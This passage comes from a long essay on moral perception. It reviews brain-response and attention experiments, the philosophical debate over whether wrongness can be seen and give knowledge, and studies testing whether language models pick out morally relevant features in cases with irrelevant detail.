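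Other studies differ on when moral content first affects brain responses. In 2012, Jean Decety and Stephanie Cacioppo reported that responses to deliberate and accidental harm differed after 62 milliseconds. Signals from the eyes have barely reached the visual cortex by then, so a visual difference between the scenes is a more likely cause than an understanding of intent. In *Online processing of moral transgressions*, Leuthold, Filik and colleagues had people read short stories about everyday life. Moral violations produced a larger response at about 200 milliseconds, but so did statements that merely conflicted with general knowledge. A response specific to moral violations began only at about 320 milliseconds.

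The studies also disagree about whether good or bad actions produce stronger early responses. Keith Yoder and Decety found stronger responses to good actions, while Tao and colleagues found the opposite. Words, stories and pictures take different amounts of time to understand, which could explain some of the disagreement about timing, but it doesn't explain this conflict, since both studies used pictures.

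Another problem is that researchers often test few people and choose in advance which electrodes and time windows to analyse. *Temporal dynamics of implicit moral evaluation* (2024) avoids this by recording from 66 adults and searching the whole recording, with a correction for the number of comparisons. Its title describes a progression "from empathy for pain to mentalizing", or thinking about other people's mental states. If that order is right, the earliest response to seeing one person hurt another may be a response to the pain, and would be much the same if a falling branch had caused the injury.

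### Unexpected immoral pictures

The newest study tests whether the brain registers immoral scenes that people have no reason to look at. It uses the mismatch response, a change in brain activity when something rare interrupts a regular series. For example, a fearful face among many happy ones produces a mismatch response even when people are busy with another task.

In *Automatic detection of moral information* (2026), Sun, Guo and colleagues showed 20 students in China long series of pictures, each for 300 milliseconds. They used 12 pictures of moral behaviour and 12 of immoral behaviour, mostly from the Socio-Moral Image Database, a collection of pictures rated for their moral content. In some series, most of the pictures were moral and an occasional one was immoral, and in others it was the other way round. The researchers could compare responses to immoral pictures when they were rare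 and when they were common, so the colours or shapes in a particular picture couldn't by themselves explain any difference.

The students also did two different tasks. In one, they pressed a key when a small cross in the middle of the screen changed, so they could ignore the pictures behind it. In the other, they looked for pictures of a house or a forest, so they had to attend to the pictures but not to their moral content.

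Between 100 and 250 milliseconds after a picture appeared, rare immoral pictures produced a stronger response than common ones, by about half a microvolt. Moral pictures showed no such difference in that window, but between 300 and 400 milliseconds both kinds produced a stronger response when they were rare. The task made no detectable difference to either response. Sun and colleagues conclude that the brain detects changes in moral content automatically and is especially quick to detect immoral content.

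The pictures differed in harm as well as morality, with the immoral ones scoring 7.0 for harm on a scale from 1 to 9 and the moral ones 1.4. They also weren't matched for pleasantness, and immoral scenes often contain blood, injuries or people fighting. Comparing each kind of picture with itself doesn't remove this problem. If many of the immoral pictures showed people struggling, a struggle would be unusual in a series of peaceful scenes, and the brain could respond to it without registering any wrongdoing. Sun and colleagues accept that they may have measured a general sensitivity to threat.

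They also included no neutral pictures as rare items, so their results don't separate a response to moral change from a response to other kinds of change. Researchers could separate wrongness from injury by comparing responses to pictures of a man hurt in an accidental fall downstairs and of a woman quietly taking a wallet from someone's coat. If the early response depends on immorality, the theft should produce it and the fall shouldn't.

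The study had only 20 participants, so finding no difference between the two tasks is weak evidence that attention doesn't matter. The researchers also chose their electrodes and time windows after looking at the averaged responses, which makes it easier to mistake chance variation for a real effect.

### What remains after the controls

No study so far deals with all the obvious alternatives at once. The table compares three that each deal with some of them.

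| | Emotional arousal | Pleasantness | Visible injury | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gantman and Van Bavel (word detection) | Adjusted for in their 2014 analysis | Adjusted for | None, because they used words | 79 and 85 |
| Yang and colleagues (brain responses to phrases) | Immoral and disgusting phrases matched | Immoral and disgusting phrases matched | None, because they used words | 27 |
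| Sun and colleagues (brain responses to pictures) | No reliable difference | Not matched | Not matched | 20 |

The advantage for moral words remains after controlling for emotion, and visible injury can't explain it. The main remaining doubt is whether it comes from the words' moral content or simply from their being related to each other. In the brain studies, responses to morally charged material can differ from responses to other material within about a third of a second, but the earliest differences may reflect threat, unpleasantness or surprise rather than moral content.

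These materials also differ greatly from the scene on the train. Recognising the word "suffer" is part of reading, and someone could do it very quickly while missing the suffering of the woman beside him. The pictures are closer to real scenes, but they show fairly obvious harm or help. A picture of a woman shifting two bags from hand to hand would probably score low for harm and even lower for arousal. If the early response depends on striking signs of harm, it would explain little about why Joan notices the woman.

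### Automatic attention

When people respond to something during an unrelated task, they may still have paid attention to it. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the pictures appeared directly behind the cross that the students were watching. The students detected 91 per cent of the changes to the cross, but they could also have glanced at the pictures, each of which appeared about 100 times. Nobody systematically asked them afterwards what they had noticed, so some may have known that they were looking at assaults.

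To test whether moral content draws attention, researchers have to measure where attention goes or how much it interferes with other tasks. William Brady, Gantman and Van Bavel reported in 2020 that moral and emotional words capture attention more than neutral words do. In 2013, Mitchell Callan, Heather Ferguson and Markus Bindemann tracked people's eyes as they looked at scenes and listened to a story. After hearing that a character had behaved well or badly, people tended to look towards a good or bad outcome that might happen to him. Knowing how someone has behaved can therefore guide where people look, although these participants, unlike Joan, already knew the moral facts.

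A stronger test would give people a demanding task while showing a moral scene elsewhere on the screen. If the scene slows them down or draws their eyes more than an equally unpleasant and unusual scene does, its moral content probably captured their attention. This still wouldn't show that moral content directly affects vision because, as Firestone and Scholl point out, attention can make things look clearer or larger whatever the reason for attending. If a loud noise had made Joan look at the woman's hands, they would have looked just as clear.

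### Changed visual experience

Some researchers have tried to test visual experience more directly by teaching people moral facts about neutral-looking faces, so that appearance couldn't reveal who had behaved badly. In 2011, Eric Anderson and colleagues showed a face to one eye and a house to the other. People usually see two such images alternately, each for a few seconds. Faces that participants had learned to associate with negative gossip stayed visible for longer than faces with positive or neutral gossip. But in a later study with a related technique, in which flashing patterns temporarily hide a face, such gossip didn't affect how soon the face became visible.

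Shirai and Ogawa (2022), in *Morality extracted under crowding impairs face identification*, used a third method based on crowding, the difficulty of identifying something in the corner of the eye when similar things surround it. Sixteen students first learned about four people, two who had done bad things, such as hiding a company's money abroad so that its employees lost pay, and two who had done only ordinary things, such as shopping for T-shirts. One of the four faces then appeared off to the side for 200 milliseconds, either alone or among six other faces. The students had to say whether the person was bad or, in a separate block, whether the person was a man or a woman.

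When other faces surrounded the target, students judged the "bad" people correctly more often than the "not bad" ones. They were no better at telling men from women among the "bad" people than among the "not bad" ones. Shirai and Ogawa conclude that people can detect immorality even when they can't see a face well.

The difference in accuracy doesn't show that immoral faces have a special advantage. When there are equal numbers of good and bad people, doing better on the bad ones is the same thing as saying "bad" more than half the time. For example, a student who gets 90 per cent of the bad people and 80 per cent of the others right, over 100 trials of each, has said "bad" 90 times correctly and 20 times wrongly, or 110 times in 200 trials. Shirai and Ogawa found a bias of this kind under crowding. They also found that students could still tell the two groups apart well, which doesn't depend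 on the bias. But with only four faces to learn, students could have recognised a hairline or the shape of a jaw and then remembered what that person had done.

In a second experiment, 12 new participants saw a crowded face and then chose which of two faces it had been. They did worse when the face belonged to someone immoral. If immorality had made the faces look clearer, they should have done better. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that people can remember that someone is immoral without seeing that person's face more clearly.

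## Whether moral perception is really perception, and whether it gives knowledge

Someone turns a corner and finds young men setting fire to a cat. She sees the flames and knows at once that the act is wrong. She may see the wrongness too, or she may see only the burning and very quickly recognise that it is wrong. In either case, she might say that she "saw" it was wrong. Väyrynen (2017) points out in *Doubts about Moral Perception* that a physicist can say she "sees" a proton when all she sees is a vapour trail in a cloud chamber.

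### What contentful moral perception claims

Most philosophers in this debate assume that a perceptual experience represents the world as being a certain way, and is accurate if the world is that way. Contentful moral perception adds that an experience can represent wrongness. On this view, if the burning cat turned out to be a realistic dummy, the passer-by's experience would have misrepresented the act as wrong, whatever she believed about it.

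Almost everyone accepts that people perceive "low-level" properties such as colour, shape and motion. Fewer accept that people also perceive "high-level" ones, such as being a pine tree or causing something to move. If people can't see that a tree is a pine, they presumably can't see that an act is wrong. Väyrynen grants for the sake of argument that people perceive some high-level properties, but still doubts that wrongness is one of them.

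He also says both sides agree that the passer-by's overall experience includes revulsion and a sense that the act is wrong, and that these blend with what she sees. If the act didn't strike her as wrong, the whole experience would feel different. But the experience of someone frightened by noises in a dark forest would also feel different without the fear, and the fear isn't one of the things she hears. The two sides disagree about whether the wrongness belongs to the visual part of the passer-by's experience.

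Many defenders of moral perception want to use it to explain moral knowledge. If experience can justify moral beliefs without inference, people who have never studied ethics can have justified moral beliefs, and nobody needs a special moral faculty to get them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects moral perception to moral knowledge through the principle that an experience directly justifies a belief only if it represents the belief's content. Under this principle, an experience can directly justify the belief that an act is wrong only if it represents the act's wrongness.

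Perception can't be the only source of moral knowledge. James Hutton points out that readers of a novel about slavery can come to realize that slavery is wrong, and Daniel Wodak makes a similar point about imagined cases. Defenders of moral perception can reply that they only claimed that some moral beliefs come from perception. But they then need another source for the rest, and if emotion or intuition can justify a belief about imagined cruelty, it could presumably also justify a belief about cruelty someone sees in the street.

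In *Moral Perception Defended*, Audi (2015) proposes a more cautious view. He argues that people see an act's wrongness by seeing the properties that make it wrong, much as a person greets someone by raising a hand. A dog can see a wrong act without seeing its wrongness. For example, an observer watches aid workers give one family a larger box of food than other families that are just as needy. Seeing this gives her a felt sense of injustice, which is integrated with the sight of the boxes rather than added afterwards. Väyrynen notes that Audi doesn't claim that moral properties are part of what the experience represents. Audi is therefore closer to his critics than his paper's title suggests, although he insists that the observer doesn't infer the injustice.

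### Two objections: causes and looks

The flames affect the passer-by's eyes, but it is hard to see how the wrongness could. In the version that Toribio quotes from Justin McBrayer, who rejects it, the causal objection runs roughly as follows:

1. To perceive a property, a person must be in appropriate causal contact with it.
2. People are never in appropriate causal contact with moral properties.
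3. So people can't perceive moral properties.

McBrayer replied in 2010 that step 2 is false on each of three common views about what moral properties are.

- If wrongness is a natural property, such as causing needless suffering, people are in contact with it whenever they are in contact with that property.
- If wrongness is like colour, it doesn't need to do any causal work itself. Other properties of a chair make people see it as brown, and they still perceive that it is brown.
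- If wrongness is neither of these, it still can't change unless the natural facts change. Someone who sees the facts that make an act wrong therefore has a connection with its wrongness that is no accident.

The last reply is the weakest. Water always contains hydrogen, but a person who looks at a glass of water doesn't see the hydrogen. So a dependable connection may be necessary for perception, but it isn't enough. Audi compares moral perception to recognising his friend Rosaria at an airport, where her colouring and shape cause him to recognise her. The comparison shows that a perceived property needn't itself be a cause, but it doesn't show that people perceive wrongness.

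Gilbert Harman, who invented the example of the cat, argued that what an observer sees and already believes fully explains her reaction, so the wrongness explains nothing. Nicholas Sturgeon answered that if the act hadn't been wrong, she wouldn't have reacted as she did. But Faraci (2015) points out in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception* that the act couldn't stop being wrong while everything else stayed the same. The children would have to do something different, such as stroking the cat, and that difference could explain the change in her reaction.

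The other objection is that wrongness has no look:

1. Perception can justify the belief that something has a moral property only if there is some way that the property looks.
2. Moral properties have no look.
3. So perception can't justify moral beliefs.

A burning cat, a forged signature and an unequal share of food have almost nothing visual in common. McBrayer replies that the same is true of dangerous things. A rattlesnake and a loaded gun look nothing alike, yet perception can apparently justify our belief that each is dangerous, and if it can, step 1 is false.

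According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this misses the critics' point. They are asking what it is like to see wrongness, beyond seeing flames and hearing screams, and defenders have yet to describe it. Audi's answer is a sense that the act doesn't fit the situation, and he asks why a perception of injustice should have to be like a picture. But Väyrynen would place that kind of feeling outside the visual part of the experience. The comparison with danger may not help much either. Someone who had never heard of guns would see no danger in a loaded one, so perhaps the danger is something people know about rather than see.

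Andrew Cullison considers a related worry. If wrongness were visible, a person who watched the cat burn and saw nothing wrong would presumably have defective eyesight, which seems absurd. A defender can reply that someone who can't tell a pine from a fir doesn't have defective eyesight either, and only lacks training. That is a fair answer, but it makes moral perception depend on what the observer has already learned.

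### Werner's contrast and Väyrynen's wine

Preston Werner argues that wrongness or badness can appear in experience, using a method from the philosopher Susanna Siegel. Siegel imagines two displays of moving silhouettes. In one, a shape bumps into another and sets it rolling. In the other, the second shape moves whenever the first does and keeps a steady distance from it. If the displays feel different to watch, Siegel argues, the best explanation is that people see causation in the first but not in the second.

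Werner's *Moral perception and the contents of experience* (2016) compares how two people experience the same bad event. One is an ordinary person, and the other lacks emotional empathy, so other people's feelings don't move him in the usual way. Their experiences differ, and Werner argues that the best explanation is that only the ordinary person's experience represents the event's badness. He assumes that there are moral facts and that scepticism about them is mistaken.

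An obvious alternative is that the two observers differ only in their emotions. The unempathetic observer might also lack some moral concepts, or he might perceive the badness but fail to respond to it. Siegel's method works best when the scenes or people being compared are otherwise alike, and these two observers aren't.

Väyrynen thinks that trained observers make fast, habitual inferences, or some similar transition in thought, usually without noticing. They combine what they see with their background moral beliefs and almost at once sense that something is wrong. He illustrates this with two experts tasting the same wine. Greg, a winemaker, says he tastes various qualities (acidity or oak, say) and classes the wine as fine on that basis. Michael, a connoisseur, says he can taste the fineness itself. Väyrynen doubts that Michael's palate detects anything that Greg's doesn't. Michael has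 probably moved from those qualities to "fine" so often that he no longer notices himself doing it.

Joan may be like Michael. A lifetime of noticing when people need help could make the step from "her arms are straining" to "she needs a seat" so quick that Joan seems to see the need. The same account can also explain the difference between Werner's two observers, since the one without empathy never acquired the habit.

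Audi objects that people don't infer everything they could infer. In a familiar place, the mind can go straight to a conclusion that it would otherwise reach in several steps. He asks whether a belief depends on other beliefs for its justification, and he thinks that a moral belief formed on seeing a stabbing doesn't. This counts against describing every quick moral response as an inference. But Väyrynen also allows for transitions in thought other than inference, and a response can bypass inference without being part of vision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Phenomenology* allows for this possibility too, with the example of someone who sees an adult slap a small child and spontaneously believes that it was wrong.

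Väyrynen argues mainly that his account is simpler, because everyone already accepts that people have low-level experiences, feelings and habits of thought. Simplicity is a good tiebreaker, but it would matter less if there were evidence that only the perceptual account could explain. There is such evidence for causation, because the after-effect of watching many collisions is limited to one part of the visual field. A similar effect for cruelty would be hard to explain as a habit of thought. The existing experiments with moral words, pictures and faces show nothing like it, so Väyrynen has the stronger argument for now.

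### Does seeing wrongness require knowing what is wrong?

If experience does represent wrongness, the usual explanation is cognitive penetration, which means that the same thing can look different to two people because their beliefs, desires or emotions differ, even when they see it in the same light and attend to the same parts of it. For example, a belief that causing pointless suffering is wrong might shape a person's emotions, and her revulsion at the burning cat might then change how the scene looks to her.

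Firestone and Scholl's criticisms suggest that the evidence for cognitive penetration is poor. The philosopher Kevin Connolly argues that learning to recognise something by sight changes the perceptual system itself. This would help defenders of moral perception, since years of training could make an act look wrong without any belief influencing perception at the time. But nobody knows whether such training works for wrongness as it does for plants or faces.

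Even if it does, Faraci argues, moral perception can't be the basis of moral knowledge. In his example, a bus cuts off a car in which Norm and Vera are travelling. Vera scowls and Norm sees that she is angry. Perhaps he really does perceive her anger, but he does so by way of her scowl, and he can know that she is angry only because he knows what her scowls mean. Applied to morality, the argument has three steps:

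1. If a person perceives one property by way of experiencing another, the perception gives knowledge only if he has background knowledge of how the two are related.
2. People perceive moral properties by way of experiencing non-moral ones.
3. So moral perception gives knowledge only to people who already know how some moral and non-moral properties are related.

Faraci supports the second step with a test. If Vera is a good actor and only pretends to be angry, Norm will still see her as angry, which suggests that he relies on her behaviour. Similarly, a convincing fake of a cat being burned would seem as wrong as the real thing.

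If people get the background knowledge by perception, then by step 1 that perception needs further background knowledge, and so on without end. If they have it independently of experience, perception isn't the foundation of moral knowledge. They also can't learn it by noticing that, say, parents' hugs regularly go with goodness, because they would already have to be able to perceive the goodness.

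Sarah McGrath had described what looks like a counterexample in 2004. Alice believes on the authority of scripture that homosexuality is wrong, but she gets to know Bob and Chuck, the couple next door, and gradually comes to believe that there is nothing wrong with their relationship. McGrath says that Alice doesn't reach this belief by finding some feature, such as monogamy, that she thinks makes a relationship permissible, since under Alice's own principles no such feature would be enough. Faraci replies that McGrath can't simply stipulate this, because Norm would have to be telepathic to perceive Vera's anger other than through something she did.

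Werner replied in 2018 that Faraci asks too much if he means that people must be able to state their background knowledge. We know a chair when we see one, though hardly anyone could state a theory of what makes something a chair. Werner thinks it is enough to have information, below the level of belief, that reliably takes the perceptual system from one property to another. Audi similarly thinks that a child who sees a stabbing could have a reason to believe it is wrong before she has any general belief about stabbings.

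Faraci thinks that whatever makes people's perceptions reliable must be available to them in some way, even if they can't state what they know. Otherwise they are like a clairvoyant whose hunches are always right for reasons he doesn't know, and many philosophers doubt that such hunches are knowledge. Werner can answer that most people's knowledge of chairs would fail this test too.

Mistakes about chairs are also more likely to be corrected than mistakes about wrongs. A person who misidentifies a chair may soon find out when she tries to sit on it, whereas someone whose upbringing trained her to see nothing wrong in a taxi driver's refusal may never be corrected. Information below the level of belief can explain how she gets from the non-moral facts to a moral impression, but not why that impression should be correct. In 2019, Faraci therefore pressed defenders of moral perception to explain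 why it would be reliable. Werner may have shown how one person can gain moral knowledge without already having some, but he hasn't shown how a whole community could have used perception to get its training right.

McGrath's more recent account avoids the dispute about content. She argues that training can make people sensitive to morally relevant sights and sounds, such as the whimper of a kicked dog. They can then form moral beliefs that reliably track the moral facts, even if they perceive only low-level properties. Her account therefore gives up the principle about matching content. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that non-moral observations make a moral belief more or less likely to be true.

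Suppose Joan thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her neighbour mistreats his dog. Let the chance of hearing a whimper one evening be 80 per cent if he does and 10 per cent if he doesn't (all these numbers are invented). When she hears one, the probability that he mistreats the dog becomes:

- (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 ÷ 0.17, or about 47 per cent

Nothing in what Joan hears represents wrongness. But the calculation depends on how closely whimpers correlate with mistreatment, and on her counting what he does as mistreatment. So something still has to fill the role of Faraci's background knowledge. McGrath, like Werner, answers that it can be a reliable disposition rather than a belief.

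### Attention without moral content

Philosophers such as McDowell say that a good person "sees" what a situation requires, but this may not require experience to represent wrongness. In *Attentional Moral Perception*, Vance and Werner (2022) recommend a view they call attentional moral perception, in which people need only attend to the features that make a moral difference, such as a wince or a red light. Since people perceive these features rather than wrongness itself, wrongness doesn't need to cause the experience or have a characteristic look.

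They argue that this is enough to explain three advantages a virtuous person has. Morally important features stand out to her, as the woman's discomfort does to Joan. She recognises that a situation is a moral one before she applies any theory. She also makes fewer mistakes, because she picks up subtle cues such as a brief change in someone's expression.

Vance and Werner's evidence comes partly from the moral pop-out effect and partly from eye-tracking studies. In one study, participants saw two groups of dots and had to report which was larger. On some trials they earned more for a correct answer, and on others for choosing a particular side, whether or not it was correct. When they had a reason to cheat, they looked less at the places where dots were missing, which would have shown them that their answer was false. Vance and Werner think this pattern of attention helped people cheat and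 hid the cheating from them. But a person who has already decided to cheat has no reason to compare the dots, so the decision could explain where she looked.

A 2020 study by Yi Yang Teoh and colleagues deals with this problem better. Participants chose between a proposed division of money with a stranger and $50 each. When they had only 1.5 seconds to decide, their generosity depended strongly on whether they looked first at their own share or the stranger's. When they had ten seconds, where they looked first made no difference. On some trials, the researchers randomly chose which amount participants had to look at first, and this also affected their generosity. So attention can change a moral decision. It is less clear that participants perceived anything moral, since the computer displayed the stranger's share as a number and they knew what it meant.

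Toribio questions how much of this is perceptual, partly because Firestone and Scholl attribute the pop-out effect to priming. She adds that the red traffic light catches a witness's attention only because he has learned what it means.

She responds in the same way to the finding that faces linked to bad gossip stay visible for longer. She argues that people remember negative information especially well, and that this negativity bias may favour those faces whether or not the information is moral. She adds that she knows of no experiment that pairs faces with negative non-social information. However, in a summary that Vance and Werner quote, the original researchers report that these faces stayed visible for longer than faces paired with emotionally charged information that wasn't about social behaviour. If that is right, a general negativity bias can't be the whole explanation. The result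 still isn't evidence about morality in particular, because the researchers didn't separate immoral behaviour from merely unpleasant behaviour.

Vance and Werner can also reply that something can be perceptual even if earlier thinking shaped it. A birdwatcher learned from books what to look for, but his eyes now go straight to the wing bar. Vance and Werner allow that moral judgement and perception may have shaped each other over the years. This answers the charge that attention can't count as perceptual, but not Toribio's other complaint, that the view leaves out what directs attention.

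To fill this gap, Toribio borrows the idea of a salience structure from the philosopher Jessie Munton. A salience structure is the pattern of differences in how easily a person draws on various pieces of information in perception or thought. Munton uses it to explain prejudice. In her example, information about terrorism becomes highly salient to a prejudiced person as soon as he recognises someone as a Muslim. On her account, his prejudice lies in how his information is organised rather than in any particular belief. Prejudice can also take the form of a compliment, such as praising a non-native speaker's English when nothing about it called for comment.

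Toribio combines this with a theory from neuroscience on which signals compete because the brain can't fully process everything that reaches it. What stands out in the scene, the observer's goals and their past experience all influence which signals win. In a prejudiced person, information about race or sex wins too often, whereas a virtuous person organises the information around moral categories. This can explain how someone who sincerely believes in equality might treat a colleague unfairly and not notice. His belief doesn't influence him when he is deciding whose suggestion to take up.

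The idea is close to chronic accessibility, and it needs the same kind of independent measurement before it can explain why John and Joan differ. Toribio also requires a virtuous person's structure to be appropriately organised, but she doesn't say how to tell when it is. She leaves how the mind represents moral categories for another theory to explain.

### When a false belief shapes the experience

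In an example from Siegel, Jill fears that Jack is angry with her. When she meets him, her fear makes him look angry, and she concludes that he is. Siegel asks whether an experience can support the belief or fear that helped to produce it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man believes that anyone in a hoodie carries a knife, so when someone in a hoodie takes out a phone, he seems to see a knife. If he then grows more confident that people in hoodies carry knives, he is treating an effect of his belief as evidence for it.

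A dogmatist, in the philosopher James Pryor's sense, holds that if something seems to be so in experience, that alone gives a person some justification for believing it, unless she has a reason for doubt. On this view, Jill is justified in thinking that Jack is angry until she learns that her fear is affecting how he looks to her. Her fear helps cause her experience but isn't part of her justification, just as sunglasses affect how things look to the wearer but aren't part of what justifies her beliefs.

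Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs. If Jill's fear would make Jack look angry to her whatever his mood, the process is unreliable and her belief that he is angry isn't justified.

The method used for Joan's neighbour shows what is wrong with Jill's evidence. Suppose that before Jill meets Jack, the probability that he is angry is 50 per cent. To an ordinary observer, he would look angry 80 per cent of the time if he was angry and 20 per cent of the time if he wasn't, so an angry look should raise the probability to 80 per cent. To Jill, he would look angry 80 per cent of the time whether or not he was angry, so his looking angry to her is no evidence that he is, and the probability should stay at 50 per cent.

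Jill doesn't know this, and the dogmatist is right that she isn't being careless, so we wouldn't blame her for trusting her eyes. But the reliabilist has the better answer to whether her experience puts her in a position to know that Jack is angry. Even if he were angry, she would be right only by luck.

Dogmatism has an odd consequence for prejudiced beliefs. Suppose two students watch a Black man give someone an ambiguous shove. The first sees it as ambiguous but concludes from a stereotype that it was violent, which is plainly bad reasoning. The same stereotype makes the shove look violent to the second student. The dogmatist has to say that the second student has some justification that the first one lacks. Most of the evidence from the weapon and shooting tasks doesn't show that stereotypes affect experience itself, so there may be few people like the second student. But whether a prejudiced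 belief is justified shouldn't depend on whether the stereotype affected the experience or only the conclusion drawn from it.

Reliabilism has its own problem, which is that the same belief can come from a reliable or an unreliable process depending on how we describe the process. Joan's quick impressions of people might be reliable in general, unreliable for teenagers, and reliable for teenagers she knows. We have to decide which description counts before we can say whether her impression of one teenager justifies a belief. A reliabilist about moral beliefs also needs a way to find out how often they are true, but we can't independently test whether an act is wrong the way we can test whether an object is a knife or a phone.

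Slow learning makes an experience trustworthy only if something corrected the learner's mistakes along the way. Werner argued in 2017 that it is harmless to justification when a belief influences perception slowly, over years of learning, and this might seem less worrying than a belief influencing perception at a particular moment. His view is plausible for a botanist, but a stereotype absorbed in childhood also works slowly, and by adulthood it may feel like simply seeing what people are like.

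Robert Cowan points out that if an act looks wrong to someone only because she already believes that acts of that kind are wrong, the experience may have no more authority than the belief, even if the belief is true. She can still learn from the experience that this particular act is of that kind, but it can't independently confirm that such acts are wrong, because the act would have looked wrong to her whether or not they were. Audi hopes that perception can sometimes support people's general moral beliefs, which requires experiences that their beliefs didn't produce.

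Alice's change of mind is a better candidate than the passer-by's reaction to the burning cat. She expected to find something wrong with Bob and Chuck's relationship, but getting to know them left her with the opposite impression. Her belief about scripture can't have produced that impression, although other beliefs might have, such as that loving relationships are good. She might also have wanted to get on with her neighbours. But because the impression went against what she expected, it gives her a reason to re-examine her principle, whereas Jill's impression of Jack gives Jill no comparable reason to trust her fear.

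## How well AI models pick out morally relevant features

Philosophers disagree about whether Joan literally sees that the woman on the train needs help, but they agree that she picks out the morally relevant fact from many irrelevant ones. Researchers can test whether AI models have this ability without first deciding whether it counts as perception. Most moral tests for AI don't measure it, because the people who write them have already picked out the relevant facts.

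These tests usually concern language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and respond to what a user types. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on such tests from 2020 to 2025 and found that researchers mainly check whether a model's verdicts on carefully prepared cases match people's.

In one typical case, Emma, who reviews gadgets for a large online following, finds that a product sent to her by a popular company is poor and potentially harmful to users. She must decide whether to criticise it publicly or stay silent to keep on good terms with the company. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, call cases like this "pre-highlighted". The writer has left out the irrelevant details of Emma's day, used a word ("harmful") that signals what is at stake, and reduced the situation to two options. Readers also expect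 writers to mention things for a reason, so they can assume that the remaining details are important. A model that mentions the danger to users has only repeated a phrase from the case.

DesAutels made much the same complaint about experiments on people. Testing whether a model matches people's verdicts has a further problem, which Kilov and colleagues illustrate with arithmetic. We wouldn't call a program good at maths if it perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions, because it would reproduce their common mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller.

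### Burying the relevant facts

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments on six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. For each case, the model had to list up to five morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each mattered, recommend an action, and say what else it would help to know. Members of the public answered the same questions.

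The first experiment used 12 published cases, including Emma's and the story of Heinz, who can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife. The second used 12 new cases. To make them, the researchers chose 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351 and had GPT-4o rewrite them with less morally loaded wording and more irrelevant detail. An independent moral philosopher then picked the best 12.

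In one of the new cases, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. It is a warm day after rain, a train passes, and dogs bark. Boxes and bags cover the floors. The three children are thin, their clothes have holes, and they try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable and describes what he saw to his boss, who tells him not to tell anyone else. The case never mentions neglect, so a reader has to connect the details to see that the children may need help more than the cat does. Another case introduces a grandmother with the sentence "She had blue hair, and a terminal illness."

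Other members of the public, 590 in the first experiment and 586 in the second, then judged the answers. Each person saw five pairs of answers, each pair about a different case, and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. The second experiment also included answers from professional philosophers.

The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system *i* a strength β*ᵢ* and assumes that:

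- probability that *i* beats *j* = e^(β*ᵢ*) ÷ (e^(β*ᵢ*) + e^(β*ⱼ*))

The public's answers are the baseline, with a strength of 0, so a system with strength β beats them with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β)). For example, GPT-4o's strength of 0.33 in the first experiment means assessors would prefer its list of morally relevant features to the public's about 58 per cent of the time. The table gives each model's strength on that task, with the probability in brackets.

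| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | No reliable difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | No reliable difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable difference | −0.21 (45%) |

Four of the six models beat the public on the published cases, but none did on the new ones, and three did worse. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing the features in the new cases. But no model was reliably worse than the public at giving reasons for the features it had listed or at reaching a clear conclusion. This is what we'd expect if the models' main difficulty was working out which facts mattered.

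### What else could explain the reversal

The new cases contained more irrelevant detail than the old ones, and the models couldn't have been trained on them. Heinz's story appears in many textbooks, so a model can repeat other people's analysis of it. To find out which difference mattered, researchers could give models the same new cases with and without the irrelevant details.

The human answers were also unusually good, because each published case had between four and six answers from the public and the researchers kept the one they thought best. They chose human answers for the second experiment in a similar way, but always used each model's first answer. A model that did "worse than the public" therefore did worse than the best of several human answers, and a typical person might have done no better than Claude. However, this selection can't easily explain why the models did worse relative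 to the public in the second experiment than in the first, since the researchers selected human answers in both.

GPT-4o was used to rewrite the cases, which could have given it an advantage because it might interpret its own phrasing more accurately. It was one of the three models that didn't do worse than the public, but so was Llama 3.3, which had no such advantage.

The assessors may have been the weakest part of the design. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that the writing style of the answers may have influenced them. The assessors also needed moral sensitivity of their own. An assessor who didn't realise that the children in Ethan's case might be neglected could have seen no reason to prefer an answer that mentioned it. This might be why the philosophers did no better than the public on any task, although it is also possible that their training doesn't help with everyday cases.

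Some of the differences are also less certain than they look. If 590 people made five comparisons each, there were about 140 comparisons for each pair of systems. A standard approximation then gives a margin of error of roughly 0.18 on each strength, which is larger than the advantages of DeepSeek and Claude in the first experiment. With a similar margin in the second, Claude and Gemini still do worse than the public, but it's unclear whether DeepSeek does better or worse. More assessors wouldn't fully remove the uncertainty, because each system's score is based on only 12 answers, and one or two unusual ones could change it.

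Even the second experiment doesn't test whether a model notices moral features unprompted. According to the instructions, the questions would be about moral aspects of the story, and nearly every case ended with a question about what someone should do. John, too, might do quite well if a researcher on Joan's train asked him to list the morally relevant features of the situation.

These experiments give good reason to doubt that high scores on standard cases show an ability to pick out what matters morally. They are much weaker evidence that models are worse than people at this. The newest of the six models came out in early 2025, so the results may not apply to later ones.

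### Right answers and competence

In 2026, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind, the philosopher Joshua May and others proposed better tests in *Nature*. They start by distinguishing moral performance from moral competence, as UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of May's university, explains. A model shows moral performance if it produces morally appropriate answers, and moral competence if it does so because of the considerations that make them appropriate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished what speakers know about their language from how they use that knowledge.

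A model can give the right moral advice without responding to the morally relevant facts. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, and *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes it as the risk that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. For example, two models might both advise John to give up his seat to a woman standing on a train. One might do so because her bags are heavy, which is the morally relevant fact, and the other because stories with this setup usually end that way.

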